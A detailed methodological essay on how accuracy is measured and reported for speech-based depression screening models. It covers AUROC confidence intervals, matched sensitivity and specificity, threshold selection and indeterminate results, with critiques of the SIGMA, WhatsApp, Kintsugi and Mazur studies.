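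Many machine learning papers claim that AUPRC is the better measure when cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of this claim and found that papers often made it without a citation or cited work that did not support it. They also proved the claim wrong. Swapping a case with the non-case ranked just above it always raises the AUROC by the same amount, but raises the AUPRC more when the two are near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore favours programs whose highest scores are reliable. Program A above has a higher AUPRC than Program B (0.83 against 0.64), even though only B finds every case with a single false alarm. Choosing the program with the higher AUPRC is therefore often wrong for screening, where a missed case is usually a worse error than a false alarm.

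McDermott and colleagues found another problem with using AUPRC to choose between models. In simulations with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, AUPRC favoured improvements for the group with more cases, and in one version the AUROC for the other group fell. Depression is more common in women than in men, so choosing models by AUPRC could put men at a similar disadvantage. The effect would probably be weaker, though, because the results on real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences.

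### SIGMA: a good ranking that misses half the cases

*SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used E-DAIC, a public set of 275 interviews between American adults and a virtual interviewer. The system removes the interviewer's speech, predicts the answer to each of the eight PHQ-8 questions and adds up the answers. It receives text, audio and video, but in practice relies on the words. Swapping the audio between participants changed none of the predicted totals.

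The test set had 56 participants, of whom 21 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and the AUROC was 0.89. Tang and colleagues counted a predicted total of 10 or more as positive, which gave a specificity of 0.90 but an average sensitivity of only 0.59 over five training runs. When they averaged the five predictions for each person, the system missed 10 of the 21 cases, including three people with PHQ-8 totals between 16 and 19.

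The ranking was good, but the threshold was in the wrong place. SIGMA's predictions cluster towards the middle of the scale. For people with actual totals of 10 to 19, they were more than 2 points too low on average, which put many cases just below 10. Under the same normal assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.89 suggests that some threshold would give about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Tang and colleagues tried to find a better threshold using the development set, a separate group of 56 people, but this did not improve the test results. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but doesn't show that anyone could have found it without the test labels.

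### How much of an AUROC is chance

SIGMA's AUROC was only 0.76 on the development set, which included 15 cases. This is surprising because Tang and colleagues had used that set to choose between versions of the model, which should make the result too high. The gap might be due to chance, which is worth checking before looking for another explanation.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which describes how much it would vary if researchers repeated the test with new people from the same population:

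SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) )

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of cases and n₀ the number of non-cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both outscore one random non-case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random case outscores two random non-cases. Both Q values can be approximated from the AUROC alone, with Q₁ ≈ A / (2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A² / (1 + A).

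The formula needs Q₁ and Q₂ because the pairs are not independent. Each person belongs to many pairs, so one depressed person with an unusually low score puts many pairs in the wrong order. SIGMA's test set contains 735 pairs, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.012, less than a quarter of the correct value.

For the test set, A is 0.89, n₁ is 21 and n₀ is 35. These values give a Q₁ of 0.802, a Q₂ of 0.838 and a standard error of 0.050. The table gives the same calculation for the development set and EviBound. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

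| Test group | Cases | Non-cases | AUROC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, development set | 15 | 41 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| SIGMA, test set | 21 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.050 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| EviBound, anxiety | 35 | 229 | 0.88 | 0.038 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

The two SIGMA groups share no members, so the variance of the difference between their AUROCs is the sum of the two variances. The difference is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.094, and its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.31, so chance could explain it. There may also be a real difference, since PHQ-8 totals were higher and more spread out in the test set, but 112 people are too few to tell.

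Tang and colleagues report the two results as 0.89 ± 0.02 and 0.76 ± 0.01. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs, each starting from different random numbers and all tested on the same people. They measure how much the results vary with chance in training. Reading them as ordinary margins of error would make the gap between the results look far too large to be chance. The results vary more with which people happened to be in each set, by a factor of 2.5 for the test set and about 8 for the development set, and repeating the training can't reduce that variation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be sensitive to the small sample.

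Estimating Q₁ and Q₂ from the AUROC assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but the assumption seems to matter little. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that the formula agreed very closely with a method that uses every individual score, across 40 sets of results from drug research. The formula is less reliable for AUROCs near 1 in small samples, where the true interval is lopsided.

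Halving the standard error of an AUROC takes four times as many people. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study testing two classifiers on separate groups of people needs 176 cases and 176 non-cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Testing both classifiers on the same people requires fewer participants, but small differences are still hard to establish. Gao and colleagues tested EviBound and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same people. EviBound's AUROC for anxiety was 0.03 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.08, so it may not be better.

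The Kintsugi test set is much larger, with 5,353 people. If 40% of them were cases, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.79 would extend only about 0.013 either way. Sampling error is a minor concern in that study compared with the quality of the labels.

### The WhatsApp study

A reported AUROC can be based on fewer people than the study's size suggests. In *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on voice messages from 86 Brazilians and tested them on 74 others, 33 outpatients with major depression and 41 healthy volunteers. The test participants recorded themselves counting from 1 to 10 and describing their past week. The abstract gives an AUROC of 91.9% for the women in the test group.

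This result comes from one model on one of the two tasks, with 36 women. The model correctly classified 14 of the 15 with depression and 19 of the 21 without. Another model that missed only one more depressed woman scored 88.6%. Otani and colleagues compared seven models on two tasks, separately for men and women, and reported the best result for each sex, but the highest of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

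The 91.9% figure is the average of the model's sensitivity (93.3%) and specificity (90.5%) at a single threshold, calculated as if the model gave only yes/no answers, so it is not an AUROC in the usual sense. The threshold may also have inflated the result. The paper's plots of the test results show a line placed to separate the two groups as well as possible. If the researchers used that line to classify the same recordings, they fitted the threshold to the test data.

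Otani and colleagues also estimated AUROCs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test participants to see how much the result varies. For the same model and task, the bootstrapped AUROC for women was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.00. By this measure the model was no longer the best of the seven, because two others reached about 0.94.

For men describing their week, the best single-threshold result was 75%. Otani and colleagues suggest that the training data included too few men and that social norms discourage men from expressing feelings. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. A rough calculation applying the Hanley-McNeil formula to 91.9% and 75% puts the gap at about 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the usual standard for ruling out chance.

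The paper describes the models' accuracy as comparable to that of the PHQ-9 in the analysis by Negeri and colleagues. But that analysis covered people who might plausibly be screened, while the WhatsApp models were tested on distinguishing diagnosed psychiatric outpatients from volunteers with no mental disorder, which is much easier.

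## Reporting sensitivity and specificity at the point where they are equal

The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a clinic has to pick one. Many developers of speech classifiers put off that choice by reporting the matched operating point, the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal. Abramenko and colleagues use it as their main measure, and Karlin and colleagues report it alongside the AUROC. A matched figure of 71% means the classifier flags 71% of cases and clears 71% of non-cases. Some papers report the same result as an equal error rate, here 29%, because the classifier misses 29% of cases and wrongly flags 29% of non-cases.

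To find the point where sensitivity and specificity are equal, a program lowers the threshold one score at a time and recalculates both at each step. In the seven-person example used earlier to explain AUROC, flagging everyone who scores 0.6 or more gives a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts specificity to 50% and finds no further cases. With so few people the two are never exactly equal, so Abramenko and colleagues define the matched figure as the highest value that both reach at the same threshold, which is 67% here. With thousands of people the gap between them is negligible.

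Developers have good reasons to report this matched figure. They can't improve it by trading one error for the other. A program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%, but one that guesses has a matched figure of only 50%. This is useful in a field where, as Karlin and colleagues complain, studies often report sensitivity without specificity. Prevalence doesn't affect the matched figure either, as long as the mix of mild and severe cases stays the same. Overall accuracy usually depends heavily on prevalence, but at this threshold it equals the matched figure because the classifier is right about the same share of both groups. Developers also don't have to say how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

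### The Kintsugi Depression-Anxiety Model

Kintsugi publicly released its core work when it shut down its commercial operations. A May 2026 paper by Abramenko and colleagues, Kintsugi's former machine learning team, describes the released model, which requires at least 30 seconds of speech.

The data consist of 64,828 recordings, totaling 863 hours, from adults in all 50 US states. Recordings average 56 seconds. The speakers' average age was 45, and 58% were women. Each speaker had total scores for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The paper describes both questionnaires as self-administered, but the model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, mentions that clinicians administered some of them.

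The test set has 9,810 recordings from 5,353 people. The numbers of people in the training, validation and test sets add up to 35,143, which is 686 more than the paper's stated total of 34,457. This may be a clerical error. The paper states that the sets share no speakers, but if 686 people were in two sets, up to one in eight test speakers could also have been in the training data.

Abramenko and colleagues first compared four pretrained speech networks on an earlier dataset. The small version of Whisper gave the best AUROC for depression, 0.687, against 0.630 and 0.640 for two networks built to recognise speakers. The researchers then kept most of Whisper fixed and trained small add-on modules inside it. Further layers reduce Whisper's output to 64 numbers, from which separate branches calculate the depression and anxiety scores.

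The model is trained to predict whether each person's PHQ-9 total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 27. It makes all of these predictions from a single score, with a learned adjustment for each threshold. A good score therefore has to separate people at every level of severity, and a user can choose the questionnaire cut-off later without retraining.

They then built six models, most of them reusing parts of earlier ones:

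| Model | Input | Depression: matched figure, AUROC | Anxiety: matched figure, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic sound model | Sound | 67.5%, 0.740 | 67.7%, 0.746 |
| 2. Text model | Transcript | 68.3%, 0.747 | 67.2%, 0.736 |
| 3. Model 1 with consistent scores for each speaker | Sound | 69.7%, 0.771 | 69.6%, 0.768 |
| 4. Models 2 and 3 added together | Sound and transcript | 71.0%, 0.789 | 70.8%, 0.783 |
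| 5. Imitation of Model 4's scores | Sound | 70.3%, 0.779 | 70.2%, 0.773 |
| 6. Model 3 plus an imitation of the text model's internal features | Sound | 71.1%, 0.788 | 70.7%, 0.781 |

Model 1 performed best after a few passes through the training data and then began to overfit. Model 3's consistency requirement reduced the overfitting. A model could meet this requirement perfectly by giving everyone the same score, so Abramenko and colleagues combined it with the questions about questionnaire totals.

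Adding a transcript helped, but under privacy and consent rules only a model that works without one could be released. Model 5 was therefore trained to predict Model 4's scores from sound. These scores are in one way easier to predict than the questionnaire totals, because they depend only on the recording and its transcript. Two people can say much the same thing and have different PHQ-9 totals, so nobody could predict the totals perfectly from a minute of speech.

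Abramenko and colleagues built Model 6, the one they released, by training a second copy of Whisper to produce the 768 numbers that the text model calculates from a transcript. They then froze both copies and trained the final layers on the combined output. Model 6 needs no transcription and performs practically as well as Model 4, though the voice-cloning test showed that it still uses the speaker's words.

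The paper gives no confidence intervals. If 40% of the test speakers were cases, the 95% interval for a matched figure of 71.1% is, by a rough calculation, about 1.2 percentage points either way. The 3.6-point gain from Model 1 to Model 6 is too large to be chance, but the 0.8-point gain from Model 5 to Model 6 could be. The calculation counts each person once. If Abramenko and colleagues scored recordings separately, people who made several recordings counted more than once, and the interval should be somewhat wider.

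Like the AUROCs, the matched figures are averages over several questionnaire cut-offs. Each cut-off has its own matched threshold, so the 71.1% for depression doesn't describe the result at any single threshold a clinic could use.

### What the matched figure adds to AUROC

In the table, models with higher AUROCs nearly always have higher matched figures. We can see why if we assume that the scores of cases and non-cases are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the group averages are d standard deviations apart. Φ(x) denotes the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

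The difference between the scores of a random case and a random non-case is itself normally distributed, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The two distributions have the same shape, so sensitivity and specificity are equal when the threshold is exactly halfway between the averages. It is then d/2 below the average case and d/2 above the average non-case:

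Matched sensitivity = matched specificity = Φ(d/2)

An AUROC of 0.788 implies that d is 1.13, which gives a predicted sensitivity and specificity of Φ(1.13/2), or 71.4%, at the point where they are equal. The paper reports 71.1%. For all six models and both conditions, the predicted figure is within half a percentage point of the reported one, even though the formulas are meant for a single cut-off and the reported figures are averages.

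*Depression and Anxiety Prediction Using Deep Language Models and Transfer Learning* (Rutowski, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for an earlier Ellipsis Health language model at only one cut-off, 10, so it provides a check without averaging. The test used transcripts of 3,078 sessions in which Americans answered an app's questions about topics such as work and home life. For depression, the AUROC of 0.828 predicts equal sensitivity and specificity of 74.8%, and the paper reports 75.5%. For anxiety, the AUROC of 0.792 predicts 71.7%, and the paper reports 72%.

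A reader who knows the AUROC can already make a good estimate of the value at which sensitivity and specificity are equal, so reporting that value as well adds little evidence.

Rutowski and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each questionnaire total. It was close to 50% for totals near 10 but about 90% near the ends of the scale. So when sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, most of the errors involve people with borderline totals. Many of the missed cases therefore have mild symptoms, which makes them less alarming than they would seem from the 75% alone, but the result for a borderline person is little better than chance.

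### Moving the threshold

The same normal model can estimate sensitivity and specificity at other thresholds. The middle column of the next table assumes equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.788. Catching 85% of cases instead of 71% would lower specificity to about 54%. At 90% sensitivity, specificity would be about 44%, so the classifier would flag more than half of the people without depression.

These figures are approximations, and they depend much more on the assumption of equal spreads than the matched figure does. Scores may well vary more among cases than among non-cases, as PHQ-9 totals do. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* gives standard deviations of 6 for people with major depression and 4 for people without it, a ratio of 1.5. Speech scores may not follow the same pattern, so the table shows the effect of that ratio in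 both directions, with the AUROC kept at 0.788.

| Sensitivity | Specificity if cases vary 1.5 times as much | Specificity if spreads are equal | Specificity if non-cases vary 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to specificity | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| 80% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| 85% | 45% | 54% | 61% |
| 90% | 32% | 44% | 54% |
| 95% | 15% | 30% | 45% |

All three imaginary classifiers have the same AUROC, and their matched figures differ by less than a percentage point. But at 90% sensitivity, one correctly identifies 32% of healthy people and another 54%. A clinic that needs high sensitivity would be far better off with the second, but it couldn't tell that from the AUROC or the matched figures.

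The approximation is unnecessary for the Kintsugi model. *dam-dataset*, published with the model, contains the depression and anxiety scores for 7,034 test recordings and 8,113 validation recordings, along with the speaker's answer to every question on both questionnaires. Anyone can use it to calculate sensitivity and specificity at each threshold for any one questionnaire cut-off. The results may differ a little from the published ones because the dataset leaves out recordings with less than 30 seconds of speech, which removes 2,776 of the 9,810 test recordings.

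### Choosing the threshold in advance

Some people in a test set will have unusually high or low scores by chance, and a researcher who looks for the best-performing threshold on that set will tend to pick one that suits those scores. Chance will affect a new group's scores differently, so the threshold will usually perform worse on that group.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a questionnaire, where the cut-off plays the same role. The researchers treated their participants as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In each sample they chose the PHQ-9 cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is called maximising the Youden index. They compared the results with the true values in the population.

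| People in each sample | Range of best-looking cut-offs | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | | 4.9 points |
| 500 | | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

Specificity was off by less than a percentage point on average, partly because the samples contained many more non-cases than cases. When the researchers used the same cut-off in every sample, the overstatement almost disappeared, even in samples of 100 people.

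The matched point should suffer less from this problem, because the threshold is chosen to make sensitivity and specificity equal, not to maximize their sum. It is still optimistic in one respect, because the matched figure is the highest value that both measures reach on the test set. If the threshold had been fixed beforehand, the lower of the two on that test set would be the same or worse.

How much worse depends on the number of people. If a study has 30 cases and 70 non-cases in its validation set and as many in its test set, a threshold that gives 71% for both in validation will typically leave them about 11 points apart in the test. With sets as large as Kintsugi's, the typical gap is between one and two points, and the lower figure would be less than a point below 71.1%. (Both are rough calculations that consider only chance, and the second again assumes that 40% of people are cases.)

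Abramenko and colleagues used the validation set to decide when to stop training, but they don't mention using it to set thresholds. They write that they computed "optimal thresholds" for each cut-off and then computed the matched sensitivity and specificity on the test set. A threshold chosen on the validation set would almost never give exactly equal sensitivity and specificity on new people, so the single number they report for each model suggests that they chose the thresholds on the test set.

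Abramenko and colleagues chose Model 4 as the teacher by its test performance, which directly affects Model 5 because it was trained to imitate Model 4. Model 6 was trained from the text model, but they had picked that model's network type after comparing five, apparently on test results. Such choices matter little with a test set this large, but they would be a serious problem with 56 test participants.

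The example code in the model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, correctly finds the thresholds where sensitivity and specificity are equal on the validation data, then applies them to the test data to calculate the reported sensitivity and specificity. The code can also leave some people unclassified, but the procedure is the same without that option. A clinic that wants 90% sensitivity could adapt the code to find the threshold that reaches this level in validation. It would be wise to aim a little higher, since a threshold that gives exactly 90% in validation will give less than that on new people about half the time.

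The released model's default settings use different thresholds again, so the published 71.1% doesn't describe their output. Kintsugi chose these thresholds on the validation set to maximise the macro-average F1-score, which is the average of the F1-scores for each severity category. This is a sensible method for sorting people into several groups. For depression, the categories are PHQ-9 totals of up to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 or more. By default, the model labels any predicted total of 15 or more "severe", but on the PHQ-9 that label applies only to totals of 20 or more.

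*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for research on root canal treatment, already tells researchers to explain where each threshold came from and whether they set it before or after collecting the data. The same rule would suit studies of speech classifiers, because readers who see equal sensitivity and specificity can't tell how the threshold was chosen unless the paper explains it.

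### When equal errors are the wrong aim

A clinic that uses the matched threshold, where sensitivity and specificity are equal, is choosing how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If scores are equally spread in people with and without depression, a small move away from this threshold raises one measure by about as many percentage points as it lowers the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have depression. One percentage point of sensitivity is then one person with depression, and one point of specificity is nine people without it. Staying at the matched threshold makes sense only if missing one case is about as bad as nine false alarms. If half the people tested have depression, the same threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad.

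General advice on thresholds often overlooks prevalence. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* (Bujang, 2026) recommends the Youden index particularly when false alarms and missed cases matter equally. If scores are equally spread in people with and without the condition, the Youden index selects the threshold where sensitivity equals specificity, so the recommendation is right only at a prevalence of 50%. Where depression is less common, someone who considers the two errors equally bad should use a higher threshold and flag fewer people.

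In most screening programmes a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and how much worse depends on what happens after the screening. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for dangerous or fast-growing diseases and high specificity when the treatment is risky. A positive speech result should lead only to a questionnaire or a conversation, which carries little risk, so a clinic using speech as a first step has reason to prefer 90% sensitivity to 71%. A clinic that accepts the 44% specificity that comes with 90% sensitivity, again with 100 cases per 1,000 people, is treating one missed case as about as bad as 20 false alarms.

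But a first step also has to save some work. At 90% sensitivity, the Kintsugi model would clear about 400 of the 1,000 people, including 10 with depression. The clinic would save those 400 people the few minutes it takes to complete a PHQ-9, but it would miss the 10 cases. This looks like a poor trade-off where everyone can easily fill in the questionnaire. It is more attractive where the alternative is no screening at all.

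When follow-up is scarce, the threshold should move the other way. Imagine that a clinic can offer only 50 interviews. At the matched threshold the model flags about 330 of the 1,000 people, 71 of whom have depression. If the clinic interviews 50 of those 330 at random, it will find about 11 cases. If it raises the threshold until the model flags only 50 people, about 23 of them will have depression. The number of interviews is the same, but the clinic finds twice as many cases because it uses the ranking. (These are calculations from the equal-spread model.)

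Suicide risk is a reason not to rely on the score at any threshold, and a clinic that needs to know about suicidal thoughts should still ask about them. The model predicts questionnaire totals, and someone who has thoughts of suicide nearly every day can have a PHQ-9 total of 9, with 3 points from that question and 6 from the others. At the cut-off of 10 this person counts as a non-case, so clearing them would improve the model's specificity. Bujang warns that a threshold on a test with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 may be unsuitable when lives are at stake. That warning comes from a review of 16 papers on choosing thresholds, not from data on suicide, but it fits a classifier that misses 29% of cases when its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Because *dam-dataset* includes answers to the question on suicidal thoughts, researchers could count how many people who reported such thoughts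 the model would have cleared.

### A measure for comparing models

These objections don't apply to developers who only want to know whether a change has improved their model. They need one number that they can recalculate after every round of training, preferably one that doesn't depend on guesses about future clinics. The matched figure works well for this when the models are tested on the same speakers with the same questionnaire cut-offs. It's also easier to explain than an AUROC, since most people understand "correct for 71% of people in each group".

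The AUROC also summarises performance in a single number, but it uses the whole ranking, so it sometimes disagrees with the matched figure, the value at which sensitivity and specificity are equal. Abramenko and colleagues combined their sound model with several text networks. For depression, BERT Base had a slightly higher matched figure than RoBERTa (70.0% against 69.6%) but a clearly lower AUROC (0.750 against 0.780). If scores in each group were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.750 would correspond to a matched figure of about 68.3%. BERT Base's ranking may have been unusually good near the matched threshold and poor elsewhere, or one of the two numbers may be a misprint. Abramenko and colleagues considered the differences between these networks negligible and kept BERT Base, although the AUROC for depression alone would have favoured RoBERTa.

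## Uncertain results and excluded recordings

The matched figure describes a classifier that gives everyone a yes or a no, but some products also have a third output. The Kintsugi tool that Mazur and colleagues tested gave an indeterminate result to people who scored between two thresholds. The published sensitivity and specificity exclude these people, as well as volunteers whose recordings were unusable. A clinic would still have to decide how to handle both groups.

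### Why an indeterminate band raises both figures

In the invented group of 1,000 people from the start, 200 have depression. With one threshold, the program flagged 160 of the 200 and cleared 600 of the other 800. It could instead use two thresholds, one a little higher than the original and one a little lower, and give an indeterminate result to everyone who scores between them.

| Score | Depression | No depression |
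|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold (flagged) | 130 | 110 |
| In the band, above the old threshold | 30 | 90 |
| In the band, below the old threshold | 20 | 110 |
| Below the lower threshold (cleared) | 20 | 490 |

With one threshold, sensitivity was 80% and specificity was 75%. With two, the calculation leaves out 50 people with depression, so sensitivity rises to 130 out of 150, or 87%. Specificity rises to 490 out of 600, or 82%. The program hasn't improved, since its scores are the same and it now flags 130 people with depression instead of 160.

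Sensitivity and specificity both rise because a single threshold is least accurate for people who score close to it. Inside the band, it correctly classified only 60% of people with depression and 55% of those without. These rates are below the program's overall rates, so leaving these people out raises both. Both rise only if the band straddles the old threshold. If the band lay entirely below it, excluding the band would remove missed cases and correctly cleared healthy people, which would raise sensitivity but lower specificity.

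A wider band raises the figures further. The next table shows calculated figures for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.788, like the released Kintsugi model, again assuming normally distributed scores with equal spreads. The band is centred on the matched threshold.

| Share indeterminate | Sensitivity and specificity, band left out | Share of all cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 71% |
| 10% | 74% | 66% |
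| 20% | 76% | 61% |
| 35% | 79% | 51% |
| 50% | 82% | 41% |

A developer with this classifier could truthfully report any figure from 71% to 82%, or higher. Without the first column, a reader can't tell whether a higher figure comes from a better model or a wider band.

### The study in *Annals of Family Medicine*

Mazur and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram between February 2021 and July 2022. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 online, recorded their answer to "How was your day?" on their own devices and received five dollars. Young people and women signed up more readily, so the researchers ran extra advertisements with pictures of men and older people. The final sample was still 69% female, with an average age of 37. Just over 45% reached the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, far more than in the general population. This difference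 particularly affects the predictive values.

The model combined measures of each recording's sound spectrum, the output of a pretrained speech network called data2vec, and features from a program that tells speakers apart. A small neural network turned these into a score between 0 and 1. Mazur and colleagues describe the signal as purely physiological and independent of what people say, but they did not test this, and someone asked about their day may well talk about their mood.

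Most of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 85,530 |
| Failed at least one eligibility criterion | 64,058 |
| Had an invalid audio file | 6,574 |
| Analysed | 14,898 |
| Used for training | 10,442 |
| Used for evaluation | 4,456 |
| Received a positive or negative result | 3,536 |

The 64,058 ineligible entries may be the least troubling loss, despite their number. Staff checked every survey and removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent ones, and an online survey that pays five dollars attracts many of these. Many of the entries may not have come from separate people. The paper gives no breakdown, so we can't tell how many came from genuine volunteers.

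Audio failures matter more because they could also happen in a clinic. Of the 21,472 people who passed the eligibility check, 31% had an invalid file. Some may have been careless or had poor microphones, and a clinic could ask them to try again. But the study required at least 25 seconds of speech, and Mazur and colleagues note that depressed people speak more slowly and pause for longer. The minimum could therefore exclude some of the people the tool is meant to identify.

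Another 920 people, or 21% of the evaluation set, were then excluded because their results were indeterminate. Among the remaining 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. The exclusion is clear in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, which gives the two percentages and the total of 14,898 participants without mentioning the 920 people or that the tool can return an indeterminate result. Someone who reads only the abstract will assume that the tool gave everyone an answer.

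If audio failed as often in a clinic as it did in the study, then out of 1,000 eligible people about 306 would have no usable recording and 143 would get an indeterminate result. Some 551 would get a yes or a no, and about 400 of those answers would agree with the PHQ-9. (This is a calculation from the published counts, and better recording could improve on it.)

### Where the thresholds came from

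Mazur and colleagues write that they set the two thresholds to minimise false positives and false negatives. A band between the thresholds wide enough to include everyone would produce no errors, so they must also have limited its size, but they don't explain how.

Mazur and colleagues also do not state which data they used. Their supplement mentions no separate tuning set, and according to the flow chart's caption, the training and validation sets were used to train, tune and evaluate the model. Most likely, the validation set was used for both tuning and evaluation, which would inflate the results somewhat.

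However, there is weak evidence that Mazur and colleagues set the band using people outside the evaluation set, such as part of the training set. The example code that Kintsugi later released limits the band to 20% of people. If they had applied that limit to the 4,456 people in the evaluation set, at most 891 could have fallen in the band, but 920 did. Chance would typically produce an excess of that size if they had applied the limit to other people. The evidence is weak because nothing shows that they used a 20% limit.

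The bias from choosing the thresholds is probably small. In the PHQ-9 resampling described earlier, choosing the best cut-off in samples of 1,000 people overstated sensitivity by 1.8 percentage points, and this evaluation set is more than four times as large. Chance can inflate the results more when two thresholds are chosen instead of one, but how the 920 people are handled affects the results much more.

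### Counting everyone

The paper doesn't give a full table of results, but its percentages are enough to reconstruct one. The sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are consistent with each other only if about 1,613 of the 3,536 people with a result reached the PHQ-9 cut-off, a prevalence of 46%. The table is based on the assumption that prevalence was the same among the 920.

| Output | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
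|---|---|---|---|
| Signs detected | 1,150 | 510 | 1,660 |
| Indeterminate | 420 | 500 | 920 |
| Signs not detected | 463 | 1,413 | 1,876 |
| Total | 2,033 | 2,423 | 4,456 |

The assumption looks sound, since the supplement reports that people in the band had an average PHQ-9 total of 9.7 and a median of 9, the same as in the whole evaluation set. If prevalence in the band were 40% or 50% instead, the recalculated figures below would change by less than two percentage points.

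| Treatment of the 920 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
| All counted as errors | 57% | 58% |
| All flagged | 77% | 58% |
| All cleared | 57% | 79% |
| Decided by a coin toss | 67% | 69% |
| All given the PHQ-9 | 77% | 79% |

Counting every indeterminate result as an error gives a worst case of 57% sensitivity and 58% specificity. This means the tool gave a correct answer to 57% of the people who reached the cut-off and 58% of those who didn't. No clinic would do this badly, because it would have to clear all the cases in the indeterminate band and flag all the non-cases, but the figures set a floor that doesn't depend on how the clinic handles indeterminate results. The published 95% interval for sensitivity, 69.0% to 73.5%, accounts for chance only among people who received a result.

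Under the equal-spread model, a single threshold in the middle of the band would have given about 68% sensitivity and 69% specificity. That is hardly better than the coin toss, so returning an uncertain result for these people was justified. Including them also changes the comparison with the later Kintsugi model. The 71.1% that Abramenko and colleagues report for depression covers everyone, while the earlier 71.3% and 73.5% leave out people with uncertain results. On equal terms, the later model is probably two or three points ahead, although the speakers and questions were different and the newer figure is an average over two PHQ-9 cut-offs.

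In the last row of the table, the 920 people go on to complete a questionnaire, which would be sensible practice in a clinic. Sensitivity and specificity then rise to 77% and 79%, above the published figures, but these results are for speech analysis and the questionnaire combined. The improvement is also partly circular, because the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, is the reference standard here, so anyone who fills it in counts as correctly classified. The gain would be smaller if diagnostic interviews were the reference standard.

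The row where everyone in the band is flagged may best match the intended use, because the tool is meant only as an aid to clinicians and a positive result, like an indeterminate one, should lead to further questions. If flagged and indeterminate people get the same questionnaire, the clinic is in effect using only the lower threshold, which has 77% sensitivity and 58% specificity. It follows up 2,580 of the 4,456 people and clears the other 1,876, a quarter of whom reached the PHQ-9 cut-off. A three-way output is worth having only if flagged people get something that indeterminate people don't, such as an earlier appointment.

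### Who falls in the band

Data in the supplement suggest that indeterminate results went to people with a wide range of symptom severity, not mainly to those with borderline symptoms, who might deserve an "unsure" anyway. PHQ-9 totals in the indeterminate band had a standard deviation of 6.1, nearly as large as the 6.7 in the whole evaluation set. Borderline totals would cluster around 10, so the band must have included many people with few symptoms and many with severe ones. Its mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups was also close to that of the full set.

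An indeterminate result from this tool therefore gives almost no information about the person. A clinician would be wrong to read it as either "mild depression" or "probably fine". Roughly 420 of the 920 people had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire.

The missed cases had an average PHQ-9 total of 14.2, just below the moderately severe range, so not all of them were borderline. False positives were closer to the cut-off, with a median total of 7 and a most common total of 8.

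### Choosing the size of the band

Kintsugi's released code lets the user set the largest share of people who may get an indeterminate result, according to the documentation for *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*. The program then tries every possible pair of thresholds on the validation data and discards those that exceed this limit. Of the remaining pairs, it keeps those that no other pair beats on both sensitivity and specificity, then picks the one whose sensitivity and specificity are closest to equal.

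According to the documentation, people with indeterminate results count towards neither the numerator nor the denominator. The documentation also includes a command that calculates an AUROC with a 20% limit. This AUROC can't be lower than the ordinary one and will usually be higher, because each point on the curve can leave out a different group of people who are hard to classify. Unlike the ordinary AUROC, it isn't the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so anyone who publishes it needs to state the limit beside it.

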